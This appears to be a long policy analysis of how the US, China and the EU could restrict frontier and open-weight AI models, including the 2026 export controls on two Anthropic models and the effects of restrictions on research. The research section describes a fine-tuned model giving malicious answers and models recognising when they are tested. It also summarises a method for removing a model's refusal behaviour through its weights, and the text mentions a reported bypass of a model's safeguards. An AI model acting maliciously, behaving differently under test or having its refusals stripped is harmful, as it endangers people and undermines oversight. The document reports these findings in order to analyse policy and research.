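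In 2020 the first Trump administration tried to use the emergency law to stop app stores from carrying TikTok and other companies from hosting it. Two federal courts blocked the order, finding that it probably amounted to indirect regulation of informational materials, which the law exempts. An order against American hosts of K3 would be similar, although K3 is a tool made by one company, while TikTok carries videos made by its users.

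The sanctions on Tornado Cash, a service that hides the origin of cryptocurrency, are a closer parallel to restricting files that nobody can recall. Treasury sanctioned the service in 2022, and the software site GitHub took down its code. Treasury then clarified that Americans could still copy the code, publish it and teach with it. In 2024 a federal appeals court held that the service's unchangeable programs were not property that Treasury could block, because nobody owned or controlled them. Moonshot still holds rights in K3 and sets its licence terms, so the government would have a better case there than it had with Tornado Cash.

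Supply-chain orders fit open models better than any of these instruments. A 2019 executive order lets Commerce prohibit transactions in information technology connected with a foreign adversary, and its definition of a transaction includes installing or using a product. In 2024 Commerce used this power to ban new US sales of antivirus software from Kaspersky, a Russian company, and then to stop updates. It did not penalise people who kept the program on their computers. A similar order could bar American companies from hosting Chinese models or selling products that contain them, and leave individual users alone. But the power comes from the same emergency law, so the exemption for information applies too, and a challenger would raise it.

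Congress can avoid the problem by passing a new statute, as it did for TikTok in 2024. That law set penalties of up to $5,000 per user for app stores and hosting companies that kept serving the app while its Chinese parent controlled it, but none for users. A law on Chinese open models could follow that design, and would then have to survive a First Amendment challenge.

### Are weights speech?

American courts have not decided whether model weights are speech. Rozenshtein (2024), in *There Is No General First Amendment Right to Distribute Machine-Learning Model Weights*, points out that people use source code to express ideas to each other, whereas weights are mainly instructions for a machine. An essay in Lawfare argues instead that language models are models of expressive activity and so have a claim to be "pure speech" themselves. If courts agreed, the government would face strict scrutiny,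 meaning that it must prove it is using the narrowest means of serving a compelling interest.

Lawfare's *AI Safety Laws Are Not (Necessarily) a First Amendment Problem* takes a middle position. ChatGPT may name Paul as the best Beatle even when its user and everyone at OpenAI disagree, and the article argues that such an answer is hard to call a communication from one human to another. It still accepts that weights and outputs may have some constitutional protection.

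Rozenshtein has the better argument about the weights themselves, since people don't read the 2.8 trillion weights in Moonshot's model to learn the company's views, but the argument is weaker on why people publish weights. Researchers exchange them so that others can inspect and test their work, and a court could protect that exchange without deciding that every weight expresses an opinion.

The nearest precedents come from the 1990s, when the US government treated strong encryption much like a weapon and required a licence to export it. Philip Karn, an engineer, got permission to export a printed book containing encryption code but not a disk with the same code. A district court sided with the government in 1996, and an appeals court later sent the case back after the rules had changed. Daniel Bernstein, a graduate student, wanted to publish an encryption program he had written. In 1999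 a panel of the Ninth Circuit held that his source code was expressive and that the licensing scheme was an unconstitutional prior restraint, meaning a requirement to get official permission before speaking. The full court withdrew that opinion to rehear the case, but the government loosened its rules before the rehearing. Peter Junger, a law professor, wanted to put encryption programs on his course website, and in his case the Sixth Circuit held in 2000 that the First Amendment protects source code.

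These cases did not settle the matter, though people often cite them as if they had. *The Open Weight Paradox*, for example, says that courts have consistently protected code, which is roughly fair, and that restraints on publishing it face strict scrutiny. But the Sixth Circuit pointed to intermediate scrutiny, under which the government needs a substantial interest unrelated to suppressing ideas and must not burden much more speech than necessary. In 2001 the Second Circuit applied that test, which is easier for the government to meet, to DeCSS, a program for unlocking DVDs. It agreed that the code was speech but upheld an order against posting it because of what the program did when run. Weights are further from human language than any of the code in these cases, and the Bernstein panel limited its ruling to source code, leaving machine-readable code undecided.

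The Supreme Court upheld the TikTok law in January 2025 without deciding whether the First Amendment applied to it. The justices relied heavily on the danger that China would collect data on 170 million American users. A bank running K3 on its own machines sends no data to China, so the government would need evidence of a different danger, such as cyberattacks or hidden backdoors, to justify banning the model.

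Moonshot has few grounds to challenge a ban in an American court, because foreign organisations acting abroad have no First Amendment rights. Its American users may have grounds of their own. In *Lamont v. Postmaster General* (1965), the Supreme Court struck down a law that made people ask the post office in writing before they could receive communist propaganda from abroad. If weights are speech, a user could make the same argument against a ban on downloading them.

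A licensing scheme would need more safeguards than a ban aimed at particular conduct, because developers would need an official's approval before releasing a model to the public. Vagle (2026), in *A First Amendment Approach to Regulating AI Model Weights*, argues for building First Amendment protections into any such scheme, since it is unclear whether weights are speech. Mark and Scher (2025), in *Governing AI R&D*, think the Constitution probably protects a model's algorithms but not its weights, yet they still class limits on open release as an administrative prior restraint.

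The standard list of protections comes from *Freedman v. Maryland* (1965), a case about film censorship. The Court required the censor to decide within a short, fixed time. To stop a film, the censor had to go to court and prove its case, and the court had to rule promptly. Later decisions relaxed the duty to go to court for some ordinary licences. Other cases require definite standards, so that an official cannot refuse a licence because they dislike the applicant. Applied to weights, these rules would require published criteria for a dangerous model, a deadline for the decision and a quick appeal to a judge.

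Export licensing does badly on this list. The panel in *Bernstein* objected that the encryption rules set no firm limits on officials' discretion, set no deadline once a case went to the president, and allowed no review by a court. Congress has since rewritten the export statute, but the new version still exempts most licensing decisions from the ordinary law on judicial review. The administration's current review of new models would do no better if it became compulsory. *The Many Open Questions* (Conner, 2026) calls it a de facto licensing system and notes that officials have not published the framework.

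### The bills in Congress

None of the main federal proposals was law in early December 2026. Senators Hawley, a Republican, and Richard Blumenthal, a Democrat, introduced the oldest, the *Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act of 2025*, in September 2025. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) compares three newer ones: Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act, the SAFE AI Act from Representatives Don Beyer, Sara Jacobs and Celeste Maloy, and Representative Lori Trahan's revised FRONTIER Act. It describes no separate treatment of open weights in any of them, so the general rules would presumably apply. Sanders and Representative Greg Casar proposed the broadest ban, the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act, in September 2026. According to Reason's *Bernie Sanders' "Superintelligence" Ban Would Criminalize Today's AI* (2026), it would outlaw superintelligent systems and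 any system with listed "precursor" traits.

| Bill | Status | Main rule | Likely effect on open weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI Risk Evaluation Act | Introduced, in committee | No deployment unless the developer takes part in federal testing | Expressly counts open release as deployment |
| MONITOR Act | Introduced | Government approval before release | Developer would need approval before publishing |
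| SAFE AI Act | Discussion draft | Safety standards, with power to block a release | Commerce could stop publication, but not recall copies |
| FRONTIER Act | Revised version published | Outside evaluations, no binding federal safety standards | Government could block a dangerous model |
| Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act | Introduced | Ban on certain systems, and a pause in advanced development | An open model would be as illegal as a hosted one |

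Bills that Congress has not passed lapse when the next Congress convenes in January 2027, so their sponsors would have to introduce them again.

The 2025 bill is the clearest about open weights, but it would require testing rather than ban release outright. A developer would have to join an evaluation programme at the Department of Energy and hand over code, training data or weights on request. The bill sets no pass mark, so a developer that cooperated fully could publish a model even if its test results were alarming, and the department would report to Congress. A developer that refused to cooperate would be fined at least $1 million a day, which Biometric Update's *Bill before Congress would push federal oversight into frontier AI* judged high enough to hurt even the largest companies.

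The daily fine works better for hosted models than for open ones. A company can end the violation by switching off a hosted model or by joining the programme. If it has already published the weights, joining late might stop the fine, but the copies would remain. The text defines deployment as something a developer does, and a developer includes anyone who "owns, or substantially modifies" an advanced system. A startup that heavily retrained a large open model could well count as a developer, but it is much less clear whether a cloud company running an unmodified copy would.

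The threshold may exclude the model that started the dispute. The bill covers systems trained with more than 10^26 operations. A common rule of thumb puts the computation in basic training at six operations for each active parameter and each token, a token being a short piece of text. K3 uses 104 billion parameters at a time, so it would cross the line only if the number of tokens, *D*, satisfied

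6 × 104 billion × *D* > 10^26

which works out to about 160 trillion tokens. Moonshot reported training its earlier Kimi K2 on 15.5 trillion. Later stages of training add to the total, so this is only an estimate, but K3 could have had several times as much text as K2 and still escaped the bill. The energy secretary could propose a new definition, which would take effect only after Congress approved it by joint resolution.

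MONITOR comes closest to a true licence, since it would require approval before any advanced model is released. That is the right time to control open weights, because a refusal can still prevent their distribution. Under MONITOR, independent organisations would evaluate models, whereas SAFE would place government evaluators inside companies to test models before they are deployed, even internally.

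SAFE's sponsors released their outline on 19 November (Office of Congresswoman Sara Jacobs, *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation*, 2026). Hashim and colleagues rate SAFE the strongest of the three newer bills. Commerce would get emergency powers to halt a model almost at once, but most other measures would not take effect for 18 months. For an open model, Commerce would have to issue a halt order before publication. SAFE would also make developers liable for unintended actions by their models against third parties. This could discourage open release more than the approval process does, because developers would be answerable for copies they no longer control.

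### Rules in China and Europe

Beijing has the power to keep Moonshot's next model private. Because it did not stop the release of K3 or DeepSeek V4, Webster (2026), in *Will China Crack Down on Open-Weight Models?*, infers that Chinese officials did not regard either release as an unacceptable risk. Some observers took President Xi Jinping's call in a July speech for countries to "encourage open source and openness" as a promise that open releases would continue. Webster thinks they read too much into it, because Xi also called for AI to be secure and controllable, as Chinese officials routinely do.

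Webster doubts that fear of dissidents would lead Beijing to restrict open models, because a dissident with a powerful model would still have to reach people over platforms that check identities and monitor what users write. Cyberattacks on Chinese interests are a more plausible reason, but British and American government testers had found the best Chinese models significantly behind in offensive cyber capability. Open release also brings Chinese companies customers and investors, and it helps a country short of chips because foreign users run the models on their own hardware.

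Beijing's draft export rules, published two months after Webster wrote, would cover a successor of K3's size, though the automatic licence for open-source technology keeps the burden light for now. Officials would still learn about each transfer through registration, and could later replace automatic approval with case review without building a new system.

The European Union's AI Act, which is already binding, exempts providers of free and open-source general-purpose models from some paperwork unless a model poses "systemic risk". The law presumes such a risk when training used more than 10^25 operations, a tenth of the American bill's threshold. The provider must then notify the European Commission, test the model against attack, reduce the risks it finds, report serious incidents and protect the model from theft. The duty to protect against theft makes little sense once the weights are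 public, though it still matters before release.

By the same rule of thumb, K3 would cross the European threshold if it was trained on about 16 trillion tokens. That is only slightly more than Moonshot used for the much smaller K2, so K3 is probably covered. It might not qualify for the open-source relief in any case. Under the Commission's 2025 guidelines, a licence is not free and open-source if it requires a separate commercial agreement for certain uses, as K3's does.

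Since August 2026 the Commission has been able to fine providers up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. It can also tell a provider to restrict, withdraw or recall a model. A foreign provider of a systemic-risk model must appoint a representative in the EU, whom the Commission can contact. If Moonshot did not comply, the Commission would have to act against European hosts and customers instead, much as Washington would have to act against American ones.

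### Is a ban unenforceable?

MacCarthy quotes the AI reporter Tony Peng, who says that people share published weights worldwide "in minutes" and that an American ban would stop only legitimate companies and researchers. MacCarthy answers that governments outlaw many things that criminals still do, from copyright infringement to child pornography. He thinks a ban would drive dangerous models underground and make them as unattractive to ordinary users as stolen credit cards.

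Peng exaggerates how quickly a model of K3's size can be downloaded. K3's 1.56 terabytes would take about three and a half hours over a fast connection of one gigabit per second, and around 35 hours at a tenth of that speed. The delay hardly matters to a determined group, which needs only one successful download. The cost of running the model is a bigger obstacle. Webster notes that the most capable models can need millions of dollars' worth of hardware to run at full capacity.

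App stores complied quickly with the law against TikTok. Apple and Google removed the app from their American stores in January 2025, just before the law's deadline and before any court had fined anyone. They restored it the next month after the Trump administration assured them that it would not enforce the law. If a statute banned hosting K3, Amazon and Hugging Face would probably remove it within days.

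Restrictions on files have a worse enforcement record. The publisher that lost the DeCSS case obeyed the court, but copies of the program remained widely available online. Meta's takedown requests after its first Llama weights leaked had no lasting effect. Hosts can automatically recognise exact copies of a banned file, but fine-tuning or compressing a model changes the file, and someone can upload the result under a new name. A ban would be easy to evade unless it covered modified versions, which would require a test for whether a model contains too much of K3, and regulators do not have a reliable one.

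So the two men are partly arguing about different groups of users. A ban enforced through hosts would mostly miss foreign intelligence services and gangs with their own servers, and Peng is right that these are often the users a government most wants to stop. But the ban can still be worth having if it stops casual criminals who rent K3 by the hour, provided they are causing much of the harm and cannot get similar help from another model. The drawback is that all lawful American users would lose K3 too.

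For companies and servers outside American jurisdiction, MacCarthy proposes letting companies sell in the American market only if they follow American safety rules, and working with China on narrow dangers such as biological weapons. The market condition would put some pressure on Moonshot, which would lose its licence income from American hosts if they had to stop hosting its models. But that income is only part of its revenue, and it might publish anyway. Chinese cooperation would help more, since Beijing can act before the weights are public.

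## What happened when the United States restricted two frontier models in June 2026?

On 12 June 2026 the US Commerce Department told Anthropic that it needed a licence before any foreigner could use its two newest models, Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5. Anthropic switched both off for everyone, and the controls lasted 18 days. The law firm Greenberg Traurig calls this the first known use of American export controls against a particular frontier model, in *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* (2026). Because both models were hosted, the government could restrict their use worldwide with an order to a single company.

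### The voluntary framework of 2 June

Ten days earlier, President Trump had signed an executive order on voluntary cooperation between AI developers and the government. *Trump Signs Previously Shelved AI Executive Order* (Lennett, 2026) reports that the White House had abruptly postponed a nearly identical draft in late May. The final order, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (White House, 2026), gave agencies 60 days to design a framework. Under it, a developer could ask whether its model counted as a "covered frontier model". If it did, the developer could give the government access to the model for up to 30 days before other trusted partners received it, and could help choose those partners. The NSA director would decide which models were covered, using classified tests of their ability to carry out cyberattacks.

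Much of the order was about hardening, which means finding and fixing a system's weaknesses before an attacker uses them. It directed agencies to set up a clearinghouse for software flaws and patches within 30 days, and to help organizations such as rural hospitals and community banks get defensive tools.

The order said that nothing in its section on frontier models authorised a mandatory licensing or preclearance requirement for new models. But a standard clause near the end preserved agencies' existing legal powers, so the Commerce Department could still use export law, and it did so within two weeks.

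### The letter of 12 June

Anthropic released Fable 5 and Mythos 5 on 9 June. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) explains that they share one underlying model. Fable 5 went to the general public with strong safeguards against misuse in cyberattacks. Mythos 5 has fewer safeguards, and only selected members of Project Glasswing, Anthropic's programme for defensive cybersecurity, could use it. Reuters' *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence* (2026) cites a person close to the company as saying that the government had tested and approved Fable 5 before its release.

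Three days later, at 5:21 on a Friday afternoon, Anthropic received an "is-informed" letter from Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick. Such letters notify a single company that it needs a licence for specified exports. Bloomberg's *Lutnick's letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models* (2026) quotes the main sentence, which required a licence before Anthropic transferred either model abroad or to any "foreign person" anywhere. Export rules use that term for foreign organisations and for people who are neither American citizens nor lawful permanent residents. Anthropic therefore needed a licence to transfer the models to a bank in London, a Canadian engineer on a work visa in Seattle, or its own foreign staff. The letter threatened criminal and civil penalties if Anthropic did not comply.

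Americans could still lawfully use both models, but Anthropic suspended access for everyone because the letter took effect immediately and the company had no reliable way to check users' nationality in real time. It had roughly 90 minutes to comply, according to Spencer Fane's *Ceasefire, Not Peace Treaty* (2026). Older models such as Claude Opus 4.8 stayed online. Reddie (2026) notes in *Commerce Eased Its Block on Anthropic's Mythos, But Major Questions Remain* that a complete shutdown may also have served a political purpose. Even so, Anthropic would have risked prosecution if it had kept the models running and missed some foreign users.

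Officials acted after learning that Amazon researchers had found a way around Fable 5's safeguards. The government and Anthropic disagreed about how serious this was and what happened next. David Sacks, the president's adviser, said the administration had asked Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, to fix the problem or withdraw the model, and that Amodei refused. Tom's Hardware reported Sacks as saying that the government then issued the order "reluctantly". On the day of the letter, Anthropic said in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) that the finding was narrow and that other public models had the same ability. It later named several models that had matched Fable's results in its tests, including OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and Moonshot's Kimi K2.7.

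If those tests were sound, the reported bypass added almost no risk. But officials also had to consider whether a small gap in the safeguards might be a sign of larger ones. Only the safeguards kept Fable's users from the abilities of Mythos 5, which Anthropic says finds and exploits software flaws better than any other model. Anthropic answered that nobody had found a method that defeated the safeguards broadly, though it admitted that somebody probably would eventually.

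The government has given little evidence for its side. Jeffrey Kessler, who runs Commerce's export-control office, the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), told a House committee in July that the decision rested on "our evaluation of the risks", according to S&P Global (2026). He said assessing models was the job of another part of Commerce, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). Yet Anthropic says CAISI's researchers tested its safeguards from both before and after the dispute and agreed that both sets were extremely strong. CAISI may have reached that view only after the letter went out, or officials may have had other evidence they did not share.

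Some people suspected that the government was acting on a grudge against Anthropic. In February, Trump had told federal agencies to stop using the company's models after it tried to keep the Pentagon from using them for autonomous weapons or mass domestic surveillance. *Anthropic disables Fable and Mythos AI models* (Kahn, 2026) reports this background, but also the view of security researcher Peter Girnus that a company that keeps describing its product as a munition should expect a government to believe it.

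### What customers, staff and allies lost

Earlier in June, Anthropic had opened Mythos to more than 150 organisations. Camille Stewart Gloster, a former deputy national cyber director, said that many of them were using it to look for vulnerabilities and test their defences, and that the shutdown cut this work short (Bloomberg Government, *Anthropic's AI Model Suspension Vexes Its Cyber, Tech Customers*, 2026). According to the same article, more than a hundred executives signed a letter saying that the government had "taken the best models away from defenders", though Reuters put the number at more than 80.

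These statements date from the first four days, so they are mostly about the harm people expected. Mythos users probably lost the most, because they had been given the model for abilities that Opus 4.8 lacked. A company using Fable 5 for routine programming could switch more easily.

Even so, a business first had to find out where it was using Fable. Greenberg Traurig warned that some software tools adopt the newest model automatically, and that a foreign employee might reach a restricted model through a sales platform or a coding assistant. Contracts were little help because, as Spencer Fane points out, the suspension outlasted the short outages that credits usually cover but ended before most customers had the right to terminate.

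The order also barred Anthropic's foreign engineers from working on the two models. *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (Rozenshtein, 2026) noted that this might exclude some of the people needed to fix the problem. The AI critic Gary Marcus predicted that Chinese-born researchers at American laboratories would go home. Commerce seems to have recognised the immediate difficulty, because its next letter exempted Anthropic's foreign staff.

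Allied governments got no exemption. Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026) reported that losing access had stunted allies' cyber capabilities, but named no country or damaged operation. Britain's AI Security Institute had helped test Fable's safeguards before the launch, but British users needed a licence like everyone else. Dean Ball, whose later post on regulatory risk set off the argument over Kimi K3, asked why an administration willing to sell advanced chips to China would keep Britain from using American models. The European Commission said the controls "should not be discriminatory", according to HEAL Security's *U.S. Commerce Dept Imposes Export Controls on Anthropic’s Claude Mythos 5* (2026).

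### OpenAI's limited launch

While Anthropic's models were offline, OpenAI was preparing to release GPT-5.6. The White House's cybersecurity and science policy offices asked the company to limit the launch while the government worked out how to test new models, according to Axios' *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release* (2026). On 26 June, OpenAI released the model to around 20 companies.

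Accounts differ on who chose the partners. OpenAI said only that it had told the government which partners were participating. Axios' *OpenAI releases powerful new GPT-5.6 model under restrictions* (2026) reported that the government had approved them, and Quartz (2026) reported that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, told employees the government was approving customers one by one. If Altman's description was right, the government could veto individual customers without having issued an order.

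OpenAI presented the limit as voluntary, Fortune (2026) noted, but objected to it. According to Cybersecurity Dive, OpenAI did not want such a process to become the "long-term default" because it would keep the best tools from cyber defenders and partners abroad. No published penalty applied to OpenAI, but the government had just forced a competitor's best models offline, so refusing would have been a considerable risk. Kessler later said that companies now knew BIS had "tools at our disposal" if they did not follow the voluntary route.

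That remark makes the June framework look less voluntary than its text implies. It also suggests how an explicit order against one company can become a threat to others. The administration cleared a broad release on 8 July, so OpenAI's launch was delayed by less than two weeks, but the company could not have known the delay would be that short when it agreed.

### How the controls ended

On the same day as OpenAI's launch, Lutnick sent Anthropic a second letter. It removed the licence requirement on Mythos 5 for a list of trusted organisations, their foreign employees, and Anthropic's foreign staff. Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) quotes Anthropic's description of the listed organisations as American organisations that operate and defend critical infrastructure. Lutnick kept the right to change the list at any time.

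The version with fewer safeguards returned first, while Fable 5 remained unavailable. This order makes sense because the government could vet a short list of organisations, whereas Anthropic had deployed Fable to hundreds of millions of people. Reddie sees the episode as part of a wider move from controlling AI models as objects to controlling who uses them and for what, which makes the provider a gatekeeper.

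Lutnick withdrew all the controls on 30 June, citing BIS's evaluation of the risk that the models would be diverted, according to Fox Business' *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions* (2026). In return, Anthropic had agreed to look for and address security risks, work with the government on standards for these and future models, and report malicious activity. Frenkel and Swanson report that Commerce reserved the right to reconsider if Anthropic broke these commitments. The letter also allowed a new licence requirement if circumstances changed, which could cover almost anything.

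Anthropic had meanwhile trained a new classifier, a smaller AI system that checks requests and answers and blocks suspicious ones. The company says the classifier stops the reported bypass in more than 99% of cases, but also blocks harmless coding requests more often. Fable 5 came back on 1 July. Anthropic was still arranging with the government to extend access to Mythos 5 to the rest of its Glasswing partners, including those abroad.

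### Was access to a model an export?

The June letter relied on two legal grounds. One was a section of the Export Control Reform Act of 2018 that allows interim controls on emerging technologies essential to national security. An expert told Reuters that Commerce had never used this power. The other was a regulation that lets BIS require a licence when there is an unacceptable risk that an item will reach military-intelligence users in countries such as China and Russia.

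Commerce has often used is-informed letters, usually in private, to restrict sales of chips and chipmaking equipment to China, as Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”* (2026) explains. This letter was broader than earlier ones, and Mayer Brown says that nobody had previously used the regulation to restrict every foreign person in the world, though it accepts that a model with such reported abilities could plausibly interest foreign military intelligence.

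It was also unclear whether Anthropic had exported anything. When somebody in Paris uses a hosted model, only prompts and answers cross the border. BIS said in advisory opinions in 2009, 2011 and 2014 that using cloud software remotely is not an export unless technology or source code is transferred. In January 2026 the House of Representatives passed the Remote Access Security Act to extend export controls to remote use, a bill that would have been unnecessary if Commerce already had that power.

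Under a different rule, releasing controlled technology or source code to a foreigner inside the United States is a "deemed export" to that person's home country. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* argues that Fable users receive neither, because they never see the model's weights or code. It also cites a 2016 rule in which BIS said that potential access to technology alone does not count as a release.

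Rozenshtein expects Commerce to argue that access to a model amounts to release because it makes distillation possible. But the deemed-export rule excludes object code, the machine-readable form of a program, even though engineers can sometimes reconstruct the source code from it. He also suggests that some outputs might be controlled technology if they contained information needed to use a regulated cyber tool. That argument would support a limit on dangerous answers better than a limit on every conversation with the model. *Two Export-Control Readings of the Fable 5 Suspension* (Loveless, 2026) sets out the broader case for the government, that export controls have always covered software and intangible technology and that a frontier model is exactly the sort of thing they exist to govern.

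On these arguments, Commerce's case was strongest when applied to foreign employees who could handle the weights, and weakest when applied to ordinary customers, who were most of the people affected. A court might have settled the question. Legion LegalTech, an American company with employees in Canada, sued on 23 June and asked a federal judge to cancel the order, according to The Next Web (2026). It argued that the government had exceeded its powers under the export statute, and that Fable was informational material exempt under the emergency-powers law. The complaint called Fable 5 "integral" to building and running Legion's platform, as MLex's *Anthropic customer Legion LegalTech sues US to undo Fable 5, Mythos 5* (2026) reports, though the model had been on sale for only three days.

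Legion dropped the case once the controls ended, as its law firm, Spencer Fane, confirms in *Diana Lyn Curtis Shutzer Comments on AI Export Controls in Law360*. So the judge never ruled on whether access to a hosted model is an export, and Commerce can make the same argument again.

### What another developer could learn from the order

The order named its two targets but set no threshold for other models. On 18 June, four members of the House, two from each party, sent Lutnick a list of questions, which Rep. Liccardo's office published in *Recent Application of Export Administration Regulations* (2026). They asked whether other models, including open-weight ones, had the same capability, whether Commerce had tested them all against one standard, and whether other companies would receive similar letters. They also asked whether Commerce had followed the interagency and public-notice steps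 in the 2018 law. Kessler later told the House committee that is-informed letters do not require formal approval from other departments.

Officials publicly disagreed about what would end the restriction. Sacks said it could be lifted once Anthropic had patched the bypass. Another official said the model had to stay locked down until the government had hardened its own national-security systems, according to Axios' *Trump admin blocks foreign access to Anthropic's most powerful AI* (2026). Anthropic could patch the bypass but had no way to harden the government's systems. Other developers could not have satisfied a rule against any bypass, since no company knows how to make a model's safeguards perfect.

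The executive order's framework could reduce the uncertainty slightly, because a developer can ask the NSA whether its model is covered. But the threshold is classified, and the order does not specify whether a covered model is more likely to prompt an export letter. Mayer Brown suggests that Commerce could instead publish technical criteria through a temporary category on its export-control list, so that every company could see what worried the government.

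The episode may also have made developers warier of government testing. A lawyer who spoke anonymously to Bloomberg Government asked why a company would volunteer a model if inaccurate results could lead to a shutdown. The evidence so far suggests otherwise, since OpenAI cooperated and Anthropic promised the government more access than before, though both had good reason to fear the consequences of refusing.

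There is still a fair case for what Commerce did. It had a report about a specific weakness in a product whose maker had warned about the underlying model's hacking abilities. A letter could take effect that evening, while a general rule would have taken months. The restriction was also easy to lift. If Anthropic had published Fable's weights on 9 June, people would have had three days to copy them before the letter arrived. The new classifier would not have protected those copies, because it runs on Anthropic's servers.

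Acting on incomplete evidence is more reasonable when an order can be reversed, at least for a few days, but that does not excuse a letter that left out the details of the problem Anthropic was supposed to fix. Commerce could have restricted the models just as quickly and published its criteria a week later.

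## How does each kind of restriction affect research?

How much a restriction hinders research depends on whether the experiments require a copy of the model or only an account. When Anthropic's Fable 5 came back online after 18 days, scientists who had been studying its answers could resume their work. Scientists who wanted to examine the model's internals could not have done so even before the order, because Anthropic has never published its weights.

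### Which research needs the weights

| Kind of research | What a hosted model allows | What the weights add |
|---|---|---|
| Interpretability, which explains a model's behaviour from its internal calculations | Comparing answers to different prompts | Measuring and altering the calculations |
| Fine-tuning studies | Training through the provider's service, on data the provider accepts | Training on any data, then inspecting what changed |
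| Removing safeguards | Trying to jailbreak the model with prompts | Finding out what someone could do with a downloaded copy |
| Repeatable evaluation | Rerunning a test until the provider retires the version | Rerunning it for as long as somebody keeps the files |
| Work on private data | Relying on a contract with the provider | Keeping the data on the researcher's own machines |

Interpretability research depends the most on access to weights. In 2024 Arditi and colleagues compared what happened inside 13 open chat models, six of them Chinese, as they processed harmful and harmless requests. In each model they found a single pattern in the internal numbers that controlled refusal. When they removed the pattern, the model mostly stopped refusing harmful requests, and when they added it, the model refused harmless ones. Outside researchers could not have done this through a service that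 returns only text. The result also gave anyone with a copy of the weights a cheap way to remove refusals, so a cautious government might worry about this sort of research.

Researchers can sometimes study fine-tuning without access to a model's weights. Betley and colleagues reported in 2025 that training a model to write insecure code made it give malicious answers to questions unrelated to code. They ran their main experiment on GPT-4o, a hosted model, through OpenAI's fine-tuning service, and saw a weaker effect in open models. But OpenAI could have rejected the training data, and outsiders had to use an open model to study what had changed inside it.

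Many scientists use language models as research tools. For *Critical Model Lifecycle Dependency for Scientific Progress*, Dong, Locatelli and colleagues (2026) used Google's open model Gemma to list every AI model used in each of 74,029 papers on language processing. They repeated this with Alibaba's Qwen, and the two sets of results agreed 96.7% of the time on average. A hosted model could have done the same work, but with open models, another team can run the same versions years later.

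Dong and colleagues found that 71.6% of the papers that used a closed model from OpenAI, Google or Anthropic relied on at least one version that the provider had since marked for retirement, and about a third relied on one already shut down. Only 14% of the mentions of closed models gave an exact version. Dong and colleagues also cite a study of 85 papers built on OpenAI models, in which researchers could not fully reproduce any of them. With open weights, other scientists can rerun a model, but they usually cannot check how it was made because developers withhold the training data.

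### How much research depends on open models

Nobody seems to have counted how much AI safety research relies on open weights. The nearest counts cover language processing and science in general. In Dong's sample, 53.6% of the papers published since 2023 used at least one open-weight language model, nearly half used a closed one, and many used both. Meta's open models appeared in 15,126 papers, Qwen in 8,788 and DeepSeek's in 3,815.

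*Who Uses Open-Weight Models?* (Dunivin, 2026) searched 21 million articles and found 157,446 that used a language model as a tool or studied one. Among the 2026 papers that used several families of models, 62.1% included Qwen, almost as many as included GPT. Of the papers that used only one family, 44% used an open one, and about three fifths of those used a Chinese one.

Much of this demand comes from China. Dunivin estimates that 37.1% of single-family papers from Chinese institutions used a Chinese open model in 2026, compared with 9.2% of papers with no visible link to China. The Deep View's *Chinese open-source AI draws U.S. demand* (2026) reports that WIRED found Qwen in more than 60 papers by American authors among the more than 5,000 papers at NeurIPS, a large AI conference.

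The size of these models matters as much as their nationality. The median open model in Dong's count had 8 billion parameters, whereas Kimi K3 has 2.8 trillion. Kimi models of all versions appeared in 4.8% of Dunivin's multi-family papers for 2026 and in 0.1% of the single-family ones. A rule against publishing the most powerful models would leave most current research unaffected, while a ban on Chinese models of every size would affect much more of it. Under such a ban, an American laboratory without a saved copy of Qwen could no longer lawfully repeat experiments from thousands of papers, just as researchers can't repeat experiments on hosted models that have been retired.

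Counting papers can understate how much a frontier restriction would harm research. Some behaviour that worries safety researchers, such as a model recognising that it is being tested, may be weak or absent in a model with 8 billion parameters. Few universities can afford to run K3, so few research groups would lose access to such models, but their work may be unusually important.

### When the rules are unsettled

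A regulatory threat leaves downloads lawful, so a doctoral student can keep using Qwen. Her university may still object, because it receives federal money for many departments and its research office has little reason to risk any of it so that one laboratory can use a Chinese model. Funders can also discourage applicants from using certain models without publishing a rule. If a host such as Hugging Face removes the files, researchers lose their usual source.

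It is hard to tell whether any of this has happened, because both large counts end in June 2026, a month before officials threatened Moonshot. The best evidence on how scientists respond to unclear rules comes from computer security and virology, where governments have already tried to control knowledge that has both peaceful and harmful uses.

The security dispute began in 2013, when the Wassenaar Arrangement, a group of about 40 states that coordinate export controls, added tools connected with "intrusion software" to its list. Its members wanted to stop companies from selling spyware to repressive governments. Hinck (2018) explains in *Wassenaar Export Controls on Surveillance Tools* that the definition covered software that evades detection or defeats protections and then either extracts data or changes how a program runs. The controls applied to products that work with such software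 and to the technology for developing it. Security researchers write short programs called exploits to prove that a flaw is real, so the wording came close to covering much of their ordinary work.

In 2015 the US Commerce Department proposed its own version of these export controls. Researchers might have needed a licence to send almost any exploit abroad, or to share one with a foreign colleague in the US, and the proposal made no exception for security research. Publishing a finding openly would have avoided the licence requirement, but researchers who find a dangerous flaw usually tell the software's maker privately first. Commerce withdrew the proposal that July after receiving hundreds of comments.

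By then Grant Wilcox, a student at the University of Northumbria, had already decided not to publish exploits he had developed for his dissertation, and said the Wassenaar rules were one reason, according to Threatpost's *UK Student's Research a Wassenaar Casualty* (2015). The Parallax's *Uncertain future for Wassenaar 'cyberweapons' agreement under Trump* later described a British student whom the wording had scared away from "pursuing his research". If this was Wilcox, the description overstates the effect, because he had already developed the exploits and only decided against publishing them.

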